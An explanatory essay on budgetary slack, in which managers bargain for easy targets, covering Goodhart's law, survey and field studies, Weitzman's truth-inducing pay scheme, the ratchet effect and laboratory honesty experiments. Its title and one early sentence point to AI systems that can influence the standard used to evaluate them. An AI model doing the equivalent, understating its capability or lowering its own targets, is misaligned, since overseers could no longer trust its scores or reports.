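# Budgetary slack: how managers negotiate easy targets, and what this suggests about AI systems that influence their own evaluation

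## What budgetary slack is and how a manager creates it

Budgetary slack is the deliberate gap between what a manager expects to achieve and the easier figure that goes into the budget. A sales manager creates it by forecasting less revenue than she expects. A factory manager creates it by asking for more money than he thinks the work will cost. The company later judges both managers' results against their budgets, and a padded budget is easier to meet. Accounting researchers have studied the practice for decades, mostly in ordinary companies. Some AI systems can also influence the standard that others will apply to them.

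A budget target is a figure, usually for a year, that one part of a firm commits to meeting, such as a level of revenue or a limit on costs. A regional sales manager might privately expect to sell 100 units next year but tell her boss that 90 is realistic. Her boss suspects she can sell more and asks for 96, and they settle on 93. The budget now contains seven units of slack. If the year goes as she expected, she sells 100 and beats the target by 7.5%. If the year goes badly and she sells 95, she still beats it by about 2%, though she would have missed an honest target of 100.

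### Why firms ask the manager at all

Usually only the manager knows that 100 is the right number. If the boss knew it too, the boss could simply set the budget at 100. The manager talks to the customers and has seen which contracts are close to signing, while head office has last year's figures and a hunch. Accounting researchers call the knowledge that only the manager has "private information". They call the manager, who proposes the budget, the "subordinate", and the boss, who approves it and judges results by it, the "superior". *Paying People to Lie* (Jensen, 2003), a Harvard Business School economist's attack on budget-based pay, describes senior executives who know too little about their own markets to argue the merits of a forecast, and who instead use their rank to insist on a higher one.

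So firms let the subordinate help set the budget figure, a practice called participative budgeting. They do this partly to use what the subordinate knows and partly because people may work harder for a goal they had some say in.

The problem starts when a firm uses the same budget figure to plan and to evaluate the manager. *Budgeting Research* (Covaleski, Evans and colleagues, 2007), a survey of the field, lists planning, coordination, resource allocation and employee motivation among the uses of a budget. The firm wants the manager's best guess of sales for its plans, but it also evaluates her by comparing her actual sales with the budgeted figure, so she would like that figure to be low. Firms tend to use one figure for both purposes, rather than keep two, because a plan is weak if nobody is accountable for meeting it and because comparing results with plans helps the firm learn where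 it went wrong. Jensen would keep budgets for planning but stop using them to decide bonuses and promotions.

### How the bargaining goes

Jensen describes one unnamed company's budget calendar, in which the final target has little to do with forecasting. In May the finance and strategy chiefs work backwards from Wall Street analysts' estimates to a company-wide profit target. In June the heads of the business units send in forecasts, which have to be low enough to be safe but not so low that they infuriate the chief executive. The forecasts add up to far less than the company-wide target. In July the chief executive and the unit heads haggle over who will absorb the gap, and the better negotiator takes on much less of it. In September the units present their plans and emphasize the reasons they might miss them, because a convincing case for pessimism lowers the target.

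For five years, one division in that company cited a necessary security redesign of a product as a reason to lower its target. Top management refused every time, and the division never started the work. In 1998 it lost $30 million to fraud, about half of which the redesign could have prevented. This anecdote comes from a critic of the system, and it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often such things happen.

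The sales manager in the example can get from 100 to 90 without forging any documents. She can assume a weaker market than she believes in, leave out a contract she is fairly sure of, or talk at length about a competitor's new product. Jensen argues that superiors expect this padding and exaggerate in the other direction to cancel it. Suppose the boss adds three to whatever anyone proposes. A manager who honestly says 100 then gets a target of 103, which she expects to miss, while her colleague who says 90 gets 93. Under a boss like that, some padding is close to self-defence, and neither the manager nor the boss believes the final number.

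### What counts as slack and what does not

Two different definitions of budgetary slack are in common use. The Chartered Institute of Management Accountants (CIMA), a British professional body, defines it as intentionally overestimating expenses or underestimating revenues in a budget. S. Mark Young, who studied slack in the laboratory in 1985, defined it as the amount by which subordinates understate their productive capability when they can choose the standard they will be evaluated against.

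CIMA's definition concerns misstated estimates, while Young's concerns understated ability. Suppose the sales manager could sell 110 by working as hard as she can, but expects to sell 100 because she intends to take things a little easier. If she proposes 100, her estimate is honest and there is no slack under CIMA's definition, but there are ten units of it under Young's. Conversely, a department head who inflates the travel budget just to have money in hand creates slack under CIMA's definition, whether or not anyone will judge him by that line, but Young's definition does not cover him. The definition at the head of this section, a gap between expectation and budget, is closer to CIMA's. In the running example, the two definitions give the same result if 100 is both what the manager expects and the best she can do.

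Both definitions require intent, which an outsider cannot see. A manager who sincerely expected to sell 93 and then sold 100 made a forecast error, but she leaves the same figures behind as one who expected 100 and bargained the target down to 93. Over several years, honest errors should fall on both sides of the target while padding pushes results above it, although a merely cautious manager would produce that pattern too. Sigerstad (2004), in *To What Extent Is Slack Conditioned on Munificence?*, a dissertation that traces the history of the concept, reports that the accounting researcher Mohamed Onsi gave forecasting inaccuracy as a reason why top management cannot determine the level of slack objectively. Jensen thinks almost no one in these systems consciously believes that he or she is lying. This is compatible with intent in the sense that matters here, because the manager chose 90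 while expecting 100, even if everyone around her regards that as ordinary prudence.

Organizational slack is different from budgetary slack, despite the similar name. In their 1963 book *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm*, Richard Cyert and James March used the term "organizational slack" for the resources a firm has beyond what it must pay to keep its managers, workers, shareholders and other participants. Examples include excess wages and unusually generous dividends, and later writers added idle capacity and spare stock. Such reserves help a firm get through bad years. A firm can hold plenty of them openly and still have an honest budget. The seven units of slack in the sales budget are a gap between two numbers, which can exist even if the firm has no spare resources. The two kinds of slack overlap in expense budgets, because once a superior approves a padded budget, the subordinate has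 extra money to spend.

### From by-product to bargaining

Researchers' views of slack have changed mainly in how deliberate they took it to be. Chris Argyris's 1952 field study, commissioned by an association of financial controllers, documented how budgets affected the people who worked under them. According to Covaleski and colleagues, Argyris's proposed remedy was to let subordinates participate in setting budgets. This was humane, but it also gave subordinates influence over their own targets.

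Cyert and March did not think slack was planned. Sigerstad quotes their finding of "no significant evidence for the conscious rationalization of slack" in business firms. In a 1964 book, Oliver Williamson gave managers a larger role by treating slack as discretionary spending, money they could direct towards things they wanted. E. A. Lowe and R. W. Shaw studied budgets themselves in 1968, examining how managers in one company biased their sales forecasts. By 1970, Michael Schiff and Arie Lewin were arguing from interviews in large companies that managers consciously bargain for slack. Sigerstad doubts they could do it unconsciously, since people who negotiate for more than they need presumably know it.

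### What the firm loses

With the target of 93, the production department orders materials and schedules shifts for 93 units. Finance arranges credit for 93 and may reject a project because it doesn't expect enough cash to pay for it. If customers then order 100, the firm can pay for overtime and rush deliveries, or it can turn some customers away. If it turns away orders for seven units, the manager still hits her target exactly, and no failure appears in the accounts.

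Jensen describes a large beverage company where the vice president for sales in one of its biggest regions badly underpredicted a quarter's demand so that he could beat the forecast. When asked, he insisted that the estimate was accurate. The operations staff believed him, and the region ran out of the company's core product over a holiday season. Jensen believes that the total cost of such gaming across firms is very large, but he knows of no good estimate of it.

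### Goodhart's law and three ways to look good

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that statistical regularities tend to collapse once policymakers use them for control. The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," is broader. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces it from Goodhart through Keith Hoskin's reformulation to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who popularized it. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) gives the example of a teacher who notices that pupils who ask questions learn more. The teacher announces that part of the grade will depend on the number of questions, and the pupils respond with questions that stop anyone from learning.

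Goodhart's law applies to slack in two places. The first is the budget figure, which began as a measure of expected sales but stopped being a good one once it became the manager's target. The figure is 93 when the manager, the best-informed person in the firm, expects 100. The second is the year-end score, the percentage of the target achieved, which superiors treat as a measure of performance. The score is reported sales divided by the target, so there are three ways to raise it. Suppose the year is weak and the manager is heading for sales of 95.

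| | Actual sales | Reported sales | Target | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest target, honest miss | 95 | 95 | 100 | 95% |
| Perform better | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| Distort the reported result | 95 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| Lower the target | 95 | 95 | 93 | 102% |

Jensen describes managers at one firm who distorted results by shipping fruit baskets that weighed the same as their product and booking them as sales. Others sent unfinished heavy equipment from England to the Netherlands and completed it there at extra cost, so that they could record the revenue a quarter early. In *Distorting the System, Distorting the Data or Improving the System*, Hunter summarises a similar list of options from the management writer Brian Joiner: a person under pressure for better numbers can distort the system, distort the data or improve the system. Shipping the fruit baskets distorted the data and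 completing the equipment in the Netherlands distorted the system, but neither changed the target.

Slack is the remaining route, and it is the hardest to detect afterwards. An auditor who checks every invoice will find the fruit baskets, but will find nothing wrong with the manager who sold 95 against a target of 93, because she did sell 95. She passed because of a conversation months earlier about a number that only she was in a position to know. The routes are also partial substitutes. According to an LSE article on budgetary pressure, cutting slack helps somewhat up to a limit, beyond which managers turn to manipulating the accounts.

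It follows that the score can mislead even when every reported sale is real. It splits into two parts:

sales ÷ target = (sales ÷ expected sales) × (expected sales ÷ target)

The first part is performance relative to what the manager thought likely, and the second is slack. Suppose two managers both expect sales of 100. One bargains her target down to 93 and sells 98, while the other accepts a target of 100 and sells 102. The first reaches 105% of her target and the second 102%, so the firm ranks the weaker year higher. Padding does this damage when it varies with negotiating skill and superiors can't observe it. If every manager padded by the same known amount, a superior could easily correct for it.

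The damage slack does depends on how widely it varies between managers. Taking logarithms turns the product above into a sum of performance and slack. Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse this form, in which a measure equals the true goal plus a discrepancy. If the two parts are independent and normally distributed, the goal's share of a very high score equals its share of the total variance. For example, if performance had twice the variance of slack, about a third of an outstanding score would be slack. High scorers would still be good performers on average, an outcome Majka and El-Mhamdi call benign. They also construct a case in which extreme discrepancies are common and tend to accompany poor results, so the goal falls as the measure rises. Goodhart's law is therefore a tendency, and a superior who finds slack in the budgets may still find the scores useful.

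Calling budgetary slack an instance of Goodhart's law is an interpretation. Accounting writers mostly invoke the law when discussing measurement in general. *When not to measure*, from ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, cites it among the well-established limits of measurement. Hood and Piotrowska apply it to government budgets in *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*, but the gaming they document consists of moving spending into more flattering categories, which is a way of distorting results rather than creating slack. Jensen discusses padded targets in terms of lying and pay. The founding work on slack, from Argyris to Schiff and Lewin, was published before Goodhart stated the law.

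Comparing budgetary slack to Goodhart's law is reasonable, but the two differ in one respect. Goodhart had in mind a regularity that held until somebody used it for control. A subordinate usually knows when she writes her forecast that it will become her target, so the forecast may never have been reliable. Hood and Piotrowska meet the same difficulty with spending categories that have always carried an incentive to misreport. They answer that the incentive distorts such figures from the start, and that the law can still apply when the incentive grows stronger.

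## What interviews and surveys of managers found

Managers admit fairly readily to researchers that they pad their budgets. In Mohamed Onsi's 1973 study, 80% of the middle managers said they bargained for slack. Schatzberg and Stevens (2008) note in *Public and Private Forms of Opportunism within the Organization* that the top managers in Onsi's study had at least a "ballpark" idea of how much slack their budgets contained. Onsi also found that managers built slack in good years as well as bad ones, as protection for when business turned difficult.

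These answers fit Schiff and Lewin's view in *The impact of people on budgets* (1970, reprinted 2019) that managers bargain for slack because a padded budget best serves their personal goals.

Onsi's 80% is a proportion of managers, and a manager who negotiates 1% of slack counts the same as one who negotiates 20%. The figure therefore doesn't show how much slack a typical budget contains.

### Does a say in the budget lead to padding?

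Field researchers disagree about whether a firm could reduce slack by giving managers less say in setting their own targets.

Kari Lukka concluded in 1988 that heavy participation gives subordinates both an opportunity and a motive to pad their budgets. Brownell and McInnes had suggested in 1986 that the motive arises partly because taking part in budgeting reminds managers how the firm will measure and reward them. Onsi, however, found less slack where managers participated more. In 1978, Frank Collins tried to reproduce Onsi's result and couldn't.

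Merchant (1985), in *Budgeting and the propensity to create budgetary slack*, reported findings closer to Onsi's. In certain circumstances, managers who participated more were less inclined to pad their budgets. Managers were more inclined to pad when a tight budget forced them to keep improvising to avoid overspending, and less inclined when their superiors could find and remove slack.

Merchant, however, measured managers' inclination to create slack. Matejka (2002), in *Management accounting in organizational design*, points out that a subordinate may badly want slack and still not get it, because the superior also has a say. Matejka classes Onsi's work as a measure of inclination too. This removes some of the conflict with Lukka. Taking part in budgeting could make a manager less inclined to pad the budget but more able to, and the resulting slack would depend on which effect was larger.

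Vijay Govindarajan found in 1986 that participation in budgeting was associated with less slack only where managers' work was highly uncertain. This is probably because superiors learn about the uncertainty in the budget meetings. A factory manager whose boss already knows that a key supplier is unreliable can expect some understanding if the supplier fails, and so has less need to hide slack in the budget.

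### What the superior knows

Govindarajan's result suggests more generally that participation produces slack when the superior knows too little to challenge the subordinate's figures. A subordinate will struggle to pad her budget if her superior knows the business well, however much she participates in setting it.

Alan Dunk tested a version of this in 1993 on 79 managers from manufacturing firms in Sydney. He expected the most slack where managers participated heavily, superiors relied heavily on the budget when judging them, and managers knew much more than their superiors did. Those managers had the best opportunity and the strongest motive to pad their budgets. Instead, slack was low where all three conditions were high. Matejka takes the study to show that participation alone is not enough to create slack, which seems right, but the result is also hard to reconcile with the idea that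 the superior's ignorance determines how much slack there is. The managers may have used their participation to pass on what they knew, or managers whose superiors watch the budget closely may be reluctant to describe any budget as easy.

Prendergast (1999), in *Budgetary Slack in Ireland*, measured slack with the same questions as Dunk. He surveyed 91 unit managers at four companies in the west of Ireland, received 74 usable responses, and followed up with 25 interviews. In the survey, the correlation between participation in budgeting and slack was −0.004. Two measures of participation, together with budget emphasis and dependence on other units, explained only 3% of the variation in slack.

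The interviews were more informative. They gave Prendergast the impression that the companies differed in how well head office and the finance department understood what each unit's work cost, and that slack varied with that understanding.

| Company | Average slack score (1 = none, 6 = high) | Managers who reported slack in their own budgets | Finance and top management's grasp of unit costs |
|---|---|---|---|
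| North American telecoms firm | 3.3 | 9 of 26 | Weaker |
| Irish public utility | 2.9 | 6 of 18 | Weaker |
| North American software firm | 2.8 | 2 of 15 | Detailed |
| Irish agribusiness | 2.5 | 2 of 15 | Detailed |

The agribusiness had the least slack of the four firms, even though its managers had the second-highest participation and were under the heaviest budget emphasis. Several managers told Prendergast that finance understood their budgets too well for padding to work. The firm's accounting operations manager thought a unit could pad its budget only for something new that finance didn't yet fully understand.

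At the software firm, managers said nobody could expect to get away with proposing an internal cost higher than a contractor's price. The firm was losing money, and top managers also used the budget meetings to learn where they could make cuts. Participation therefore reduced slack, but in a much less friendly way than Govindarajan had in mind.

Prendergast thought finance departments needed the backing of top management as well as knowledge, although this didn't have to mean harsh penalties. Managers disliked looking foolish. One at the software firm said that anybody whose costs came in 20% under budget would now "look a Wally". At the utility, by contrast, a manager who had worked in private industry said that no one was going to lose their job over the budget.

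Prendergast's explanation is plausible, but he arrived at it after his survey failed to support the original hypothesis, and the questionnaire did not measure what finance staff knew. The sample was also only four companies, three of which were in financial decline at the time and watching costs more closely than usual.

Matejka had a larger sample than Prendergast and measured something close to what Prendergast had only heard about in interviews. He surveyed 104 business units of six large firms listed in Amsterdam, and in each unit he questioned both the general manager and the controller, the unit's senior accountant. A controller helps the unit's manager run the business and also tells head office how the unit is really doing. Onsi had assumed that controllers side with their units and help to create slack. If so, units should have less slack when head office has more authority over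 their controllers.

Matejka found that units whose controllers had more autonomy from head office had more slack. The relationship was modest, with a correlation of about 0.2 across all the units, and it was statistically significant in four of the six firms when he looked at them separately. The general managers rated how hard their targets were, while most of the answers about autonomy came from the controllers, so the result is unlikely to reflect only how one person fills in a survey. But it doesn't establish cause and effect. Head office might give controllers more freedom in units it already trusts, and be relaxed about those units' budgets for the same reason.

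Closer supervision also seemed to have drawbacks. Controllers with less autonomy had less influence on their units' strategic decisions, and there was weaker evidence that unit managers thought less of the controllers' service. A firm may reasonably accept some padding in a unit's budget to keep a useful adviser there.

### Pressure to meet the budget

One would expect more slack where superiors insist that managers meet the budget. At the telecoms firm in Prendergast's study, top management required every plant to meet its cost budget whatever happened during the year, and managers called some slack "essential". Merchant's finding about tight budgets is also consistent with this expectation.

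Van der Stede (2000), in *The relationship between two consequences of budgetary controls*, found the opposite. He surveyed 153 general managers of business units in Belgium, and those under rigid budgetary control reported less slack. The two findings are compatible if pressure affects both the wish to pad and the chance of succeeding. A superior who cares a lot about the budget gives subordinates a reason to pad it, but she probably also reads their proposals more carefully. The Irish agribusiness may be an example. It had the heaviest budget emphasis and the least slack, and its managers said it checked each budget in several ways before approving it.

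Van der Stede was mainly interested in what managers do once they have lost their slack. Managers under rigid control concentrated more on matters that affect short-term results. He interpreted this as a spillover, in which a firm suppresses one undesirable behaviour and gets more of another. In a bad year, for example, a manager without slack may have to cancel staff training to reach her target.

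The evidence for the spillover is weaker than the evidence that control reduces slack. Taylor (2004), in a summary of the study, notes that the statistical model explained about 25% of the variation in slack but less than 7% of the variation in managers' time horizons. She adds that managers rated themselves on both, and that a focus on the short term isn't always bad. Van der Stede also found that more profitable units faced looser controls. Some of the slack in his sample may therefore have resulted from success, because head office saw little reason to put pressure on a unit that was doing well.

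### The case for easy targets

Merchant and Manzoni's 1989 field study, *The achievability of budget targets in profit centers*, covered 54 profit centers (units responsible for their own profit) in 12 corporations. It found that managers could expect to meet most of the targets in eight or nine years out of ten. By contrast, accounting textbooks of the 1980s mostly advised firms to set targets that managers would meet less than half the time, on the theory that a hard target motivates people best.

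If results follow a bell curve around what a manager expects, a target that she meets 84% of the time is one standard deviation below her expectation. For example, if a sales manager expects to sell 100 units and the standard deviation is seven, that target is 93. Such a target would not be unusual at these 12 corporations.

The managers defended such targets and said they were still a considerable challenge. They also thought that achievable targets improved corporate reporting, resource planning, control, and even motivation when the firm combined them with other controls. The point about planning is perhaps the easiest to accept, because a head office that adds up 54 targets, each with a good chance of being met, gets a total it can commit to with some confidence. If the targets were ambitious, it would be unwise to spend the money in advance. The managers' views on motivation deserve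 more suspicion, because people who benefit from easy targets have an interest in praising them.

Some firms seem to allow slack knowingly. Schatzberg and Stevens cite a 1989 study by Merchant in which corporations allowed profit center managers slack as a reward for superior performance. Davila and Wouters (2005), in *Managing budget emphasis through the explicit design of conditional budgetary slack*, treat slack as something a firm can design into its budgets, on stated conditions, to manage how much emphasis it places on the budget. Subordinates don't need to deceive their superiors to get this kind of slack, because their superiors grant it.

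Van der Stede (2001), in *The effect of corporate diversification and business unit strategy on the presence*, studied 153 units in 37 firms and found that more diversified firms had more slack. Tight controls and strong incentives reduced slack, but the diversified firms didn't use them any more than other firms did. These firms may accept slack deliberately, because the head office of a company in a dozen industries can't study every unit's budget in detail. Van der Stede leaves open the possibility that firms choose their controls for reasons unrelated to diversification.

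The case for tolerating slack is strongest when the superior knows roughly how much there is. Head office can then hold a manager to 93 units and still tell the factory to prepare for 100, which it can't do if only the manager knows about the other seven. Onsi's "ballpark" answer suggests that many superiors are somewhere between knowing the amount and not knowing it.

### How far to trust what managers report

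In almost all of this evidence, managers are describing their own budgets. Prendergast's respondents were much readier to see padding in other people's. Statements implying that colleagues inserted slack drew 84% agreement, but only 19 of the 74 managers agreed overall when the statements concerned their own cost centre. Prendergast suspected that managers were less honest about themselves. Managers may also overestimate how much their colleagues pad, because they hear the complaints and boasting but rarely see the figures. The true share could lie anywhere between the two results.

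Managers may also mean something different by slack than researchers do. One manager at the Irish utility told Prendergast firmly that he didn't put any in. When Prendergast asked whether he dropped projects at the end of the year if they would take him over budget, he supposed that he did. Prendergast counted this as slack, and concluded that the utility had considerably more of it than its survey score suggested. But the manager may have been telling the truth about his original estimates, and then met the budget by doing less of the work it was meant to pay for.

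Survey answers can also reflect things other than slack. One statement Prendergast took from Dunk was "Budgets set for my area of responsibility are safely attainable." A manager could agree because she had negotiated a lower target, her boss had set an easy one without consulting her, or business had improved since the budget was set. A manager who had padded heavily before a terrible year might well disagree. Matejka asked managers to rate their targets on a five-point scale from easy to practically unattainable, and called the result a "crude proxy" for slack. None of his 104 managers chose the easiest category. Merchant and Manzoni's managers felt challenged by targets they would usually meet, so Matejka's result reflects how managers use the word "easy" more than how much they pad.

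Results over several years don't depend on what managers are willing to say. Suppose a manager has an even chance of meeting an honest target, and one year's luck doesn't affect the next. With honest targets, she would meet her target in eight or more years out of ten only about 5% of the time. A superior who saw such a record could be fairly sure that the targets had been easy, but wouldn't know why. The manager might have padded them, head office might have wanted them easy, or the forecasts might have been poor. Martinez, summarising a study of budgeting at a large consumer products company, gives David Otley's two main reasons why budget estimates go wrong. One is imperfect forecasting models, which have nothing to do with padding. The other is a difference between the individual's goals and the organization's.

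Researchers have tried to find slack in company accounts instead, with limited success. *An examination of budget slack within an expectancy theory framework*, an accounting thesis, compares a subjective measure of slack with an indicator calculated from published financial statements. The two were moderately correlated, but the correlation wasn't statistically significant. Ito (2015), in *Approaches and Questions to Measurements of Budgetary Slack*, reviewed both kinds of measure and found no agreed method. He argues that researchers should try to express slack as a quantity and look for better proxies where they can't. Calculating that quantity directly would require both the budgeted figure and the figure the manager privately expected when she proposed the budget, and a manager who has padded her budget has good reason not to reveal what she expected.

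## What incentive models and laboratory experiments found

In a laboratory, researchers can learn the figure a manager would normally keep private. They either measure how much a participant can produce or tell her what an imaginary project will cost, then compare that figure with the budget she proposes.

Most of these experiments test a prediction from agency theory, the branch of economics that studies people who act on someone else's behalf. The theory assumes that a subordinate cares only about her own money and leisure and doesn't mind lying. It predicts that if she has private information about her capability, and her pay depends on beating a target, she will understate what she can do.

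In *The Effects of Reputation and Ethics on Budgetary Slack*, Stevens (2002) offered students $1.35 a round plus five cents for each unit they produced above a budget they chose themselves. A student who expected to produce 15 units would earn $1.35 with an honest budget and $2.10 with a budget of zero, so agency theory predicts that everyone will choose zero.

### A pay formula that rewards honest forecasts

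A firm could try to remove the incentive to understate by changing how it pays people. In *The new Soviet incentive model*, Weitzman (1976) analysed a bonus scheme that the Soviet Union introduced in 1971. Factories could choose their own targets, and a higher target brought a larger bonus. Economists call this a truth-inducing pay scheme. In simplified form, it pays the manager *b* for each unit she forecasts, adds *a* for each unit she produces above the forecast, and deducts *c* for each unit she falls short. The rates must satisfy *a* < *b* < *c*.

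Suppose a = 0.2, b = 0.4 and c = 0.6, and the manager knows she will produce 100 units.

| Forecast | Pay for the forecast | Adjustment for actual output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 36 | +2 | 38 |
| 100 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 110 | 44 | −6 | 38 |

Below 100, each unit she adds to the forecast earns her 0.4 and loses her 0.2, so she gains by raising it. Above 100, each added unit still earns 0.4 but brings a penalty of 0.6, so she does best by forecasting exactly 100. She still has a reason to keep working after submitting the forecast, because each extra unit she produces is worth at least 0.2.

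Weitzman suggested that planners match the rates to what output is worth to everyone else. The rate b would reflect the value of a unit that others could plan on, and the rate a would reflect the value of an unexpected unit. The rate c would reflect the damage when a promised unit didn't arrive, which could be severe if other factories were waiting for that component.

Managers rarely know their output in advance. Weitzman showed that a manager who wants the highest average bonus will choose the forecast at which

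probability of meeting the forecast = (c − b) ÷ (c − a)

With the rates above, this is 0.2 ÷ 0.4, or one half, so she names a figure she is as likely to meet as to miss. If the planners raised c to 1.0, she would name a figure she expected to meet 75% of the time. The planners could therefore ask for cautious forecasts and know how cautious those forecasts were.

This works less well if the manager dislikes risk. Each lost unit of output costs her 0.2 when output is above her forecast and 0.6 when it is below. A lower forecast therefore makes her income steadier, and she may accept a slightly smaller average bonus in return. The planners can't easily correct for this, because they don't know how much she dislikes risk.

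A more serious problem is the ratchet effect, the incentive to hold back performance now because good results raise later targets. Under the Soviet scheme, planners first assigned a tentative target with a bonus attached, and the factory then raised or lowered both. Suppose the planners raise next year's tentative target by one unit for every extra unit the factory produces this year. A manager who forecasts and delivers an extra unit earns 0.4 now and loses 0.4 next year, so she gains nothing from the extra work. She may prefer to produce less and honestly forecast the lower output.

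Because planners intended to fix the targets and rates for five years at a time, Weitzman thought the Soviet scheme would reduce this problem, but not remove it. In *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980), he called using current performance to set future targets an almost universal feature of economic planning.

In a 1991 experiment lasting several periods, Chow, Cooper and Haddad tested ratchets and pay schemes together. According to Stevens, they found that setting a minimum budget from past results reduced slack as much as truth-inducing pay did. This is encouraging for firms that base budgets on last year's results, but Stevens also notes that the early slack experiments lasted three periods at most, which gave participants little time to benefit from holding back.

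Later experiments found that people do hold back. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, observed substantial ratchet effects when the labour market had no competition. Competition nearly eliminated them, whether market conditions favoured firms or workers. In a separate experiment with a real work task, the economist Briggs Depew and a co-author found that the effect re-emerged when workers could communicate, perhaps because they could agree to restrict output. Managers inside firms often meet both conditions, with few competitors for their exact jobs and many colleagues to talk to.

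### Jensen's proposal to take budgets out of pay

Under Jensen's proposal, a firm could, for example, pay the manager 0.4 for every unit she sold, regardless of the budget. She would earn 40 for selling 100 units whether she had forecast 90 or 110, so she would gain nothing from a low forecast.

But she would gain nothing from an accurate forecast either. Weitzman had considered the same idea in 1976 and objected that it would only suit situations where nobody needed to coordinate. Other factories have to know roughly how much of a component is coming, because a shortage can be disastrous and an unexpected surplus is practically worthless. Jensen's proposal therefore relies on managers' goodwill to forecast carefully and truthfully, since they have no financial reason to do so. That may be realistic, because a manager can also suffer when her own supplies or staffing are wrong.

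The experimental evidence on the proposal is mixed. In *Are You Paying Your Employees to Cheat*, participants solved anagrams and were paid through a bonus for reaching a target, a fixed rate per word, or a tournament. They produced similar numbers of correct words under all three schemes, but claimed more words they hadn't found when they had a target. This supports Jensen, although the participants were exaggerating their results and had no say in the target.

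Fisher, Maines and colleagues (2002), in *Using Budgets for Performance Evaluation*, found that slack disappeared and subordinates worked harder when superiors used budgets both to allocate resources and to evaluate performance. Firms might therefore do better to use budgets for both purposes. Slack probably disappeared because a subordinate who proposed a low target also risked getting fewer resources. Jensen blamed the dual use of budgets for much of the lying, but here the incentive to secure resources seems to have offset the incentive to propose an easy target.

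### The first slack experiments

In Young's 1985 experiment, participants did a simple production task and proposed the budget their work would be judged against. Agency theory predicts more slack from people with private information about their capability, but Stevens reports that private information made no significant difference to slack in this experiment.

Young found that more risk-averse participants created more slack. Participants also felt more social pressure to be truthful when the superior knew their capability, and those who felt more pressure created less slack. According to Stevens, researchers running later budgeting experiments mostly ignored this kind of pressure.

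Chow, Cooper and Waller (1988), in *Participative budgeting*, varied both whether subordinates had private information and how they were paid. Truth-inducing pay led to significantly less slack than pay that rewarded padding when only subordinates knew what they could do, but slack was about the same under both schemes when superiors knew too. This fits what managers told Prendergast about finance departments that understood their costs, since a firm that already knows what its managers can achieve has little need for pay that induces truthful reporting. In another 1988 experiment, Waller found that switching to truth-inducing pay reduced slack significantly only among risk-neutral participants, as Weitzman's analysis would suggest.

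These results broadly supported agency theory, but participants created far less slack than the theory predicted. Waller's participants set budgets at about 80% of what they expected to produce, even though a budget of zero would have paid best. Stevens suspected that embarrassment might be part of the reason. In some of the early experiments, the experimenters or other participants counted each person's output, so they could see who had padded their budget.

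He therefore had 52 students translate numbers into letters on computers that didn't reveal their output to anyone else. By the fifth round, average slack was 41% of expected output. It was 60% among students who gave the manager no information and 26% among those who reported only their budget. Students who reported both their budget and their previous output averaged 36%, but this wasn't significantly different, statistically, from the budget-only group.

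Students who told the manager less also cared less about what he thought of their budgets, but they were about as likely as the other students to consider padding unethical. Students who had either concern more strongly tended to build in less slack. Stevens concluded that reputation restrains people only when others can see what they do, while ethics also restrains them in private. This is plausible, but Stevens measured both concerns after the experiment, when students who had padded heavily had a motive to decide that padding was acceptable.

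### How much people lie about a known cost

Evans and colleagues developed a simpler test of honesty in 2001. A participant playing a manager learns exactly what a project will cost, asks headquarters for the money, and keeps whatever the project doesn't use. Headquarters knows only the range of possible costs, always approves the request, and never learns the actual cost.

If a project costs 5,000 and the manager can ask for up to 6,000, agency theory predicts that she will ask for 6,000. Evans and colleagues measured honesty as one minus the share of the available slack that the manager takes. Asking for 6,000 scores 0, asking for 5,500 scores 0.5, and asking for 5,000 scores 1. They found that people often gave up money to report honestly, or at least to lie by less than they could.

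Not every experiment has found this restraint. Gibson and colleagues, who study the personal cost of lying, mention a 1989 experiment by Baiman and Lewis in which people lied for even a tiny payoff.

The restraint also depends on whether people can find an excuse. Church, Hannan and Kuang (2012), in *Shared interest and honesty in budget reporting*, gave each manager an assistant who took no part in the budget. Managers scored 0.19 for honesty when they kept all the slack and 0.10 when they split it equally with the assistant. The difference was statistically significant on a one-sided test but would not have been on the stricter two-sided test. The researchers adjusted the payments so that a manager earned the same from each unit of slack in both cases. They argue that sharing let managers tell themselves they were helping somebody.

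Nearly all the managers who shared their slack assumed the assistant wanted a padded budget. When Church and colleagues asked 45 assistants in a second experiment, 17 said the manager shouldn't inflate the budget at all, and none favoured inflating it to the maximum. Managers who learned that their assistant wanted an honest budget scored 0.62, compared with 0.23 for those who learned that their assistant favoured padding and 0.25 for those who were told nothing. The managers who were told nothing behaved as though their assistants approved of padding, which suggests that a firm might reduce slack just by letting people know that their colleagues disapprove. But each manager made only one decision, so the effect might fade over time.

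### When the superior can reject the budget

In most firms, a superior can refuse a budget she doesn't believe. Rankin, Schwartz and Young argued in 2008 that this power could change the nature of the subordinate's decision. They also pointed out that low slack doesn't necessarily show honesty, because a subordinate might leave some money for the superior out of fairness.

To separate the two motives, the researchers had some subordinates state what a project would cost and others simply propose how to divide the profit. Suppose a project brings in 200 and costs 80. A subordinate who claims that it costs 140 leaves the superior with 60, and so does one who offers her 60, but only the first has lied. When subordinates had the final say, those who had to state a cost took less slack. When the superior could reject the proposal, having to state a cost made no difference to the slack they took.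 Questionnaire answers suggested that in that case subordinates saw the exchange more as a negotiation than as a moral choice.

Douthit and Stevens (2015), in *The Robustness of Honesty Effects on Budget Proposals*, thought that concern for fairness might have outweighed concern for honesty. A subordinate who can see what the superior earns may think about an equal split, but an honest report gives the superior the entire profit. Douthit and Stevens therefore hid the superior's pay from some subordinates. In a second experiment, they also let the superior set the subordinate's salary. The table shows how much of the available slack subordinates claimed.

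| | Proposed a split | Stated a cost |
|---|---|---|
| Knew the superior's pay | 56% | 49% |
| Did not know the superior's pay | 61% | 41% |
| Did not know it, and the superior set their salary | 66% | 51% |

When subordinates didn't know the superior's pay, having to state a cost rather than propose a split reduced slack by 20 percentage points. Superiors earned an average of 49 experimental dollars from the project when subordinates stated a cost, compared with 30 when they proposed a split. When subordinates knew the superior's pay, slack fell by only seven points, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

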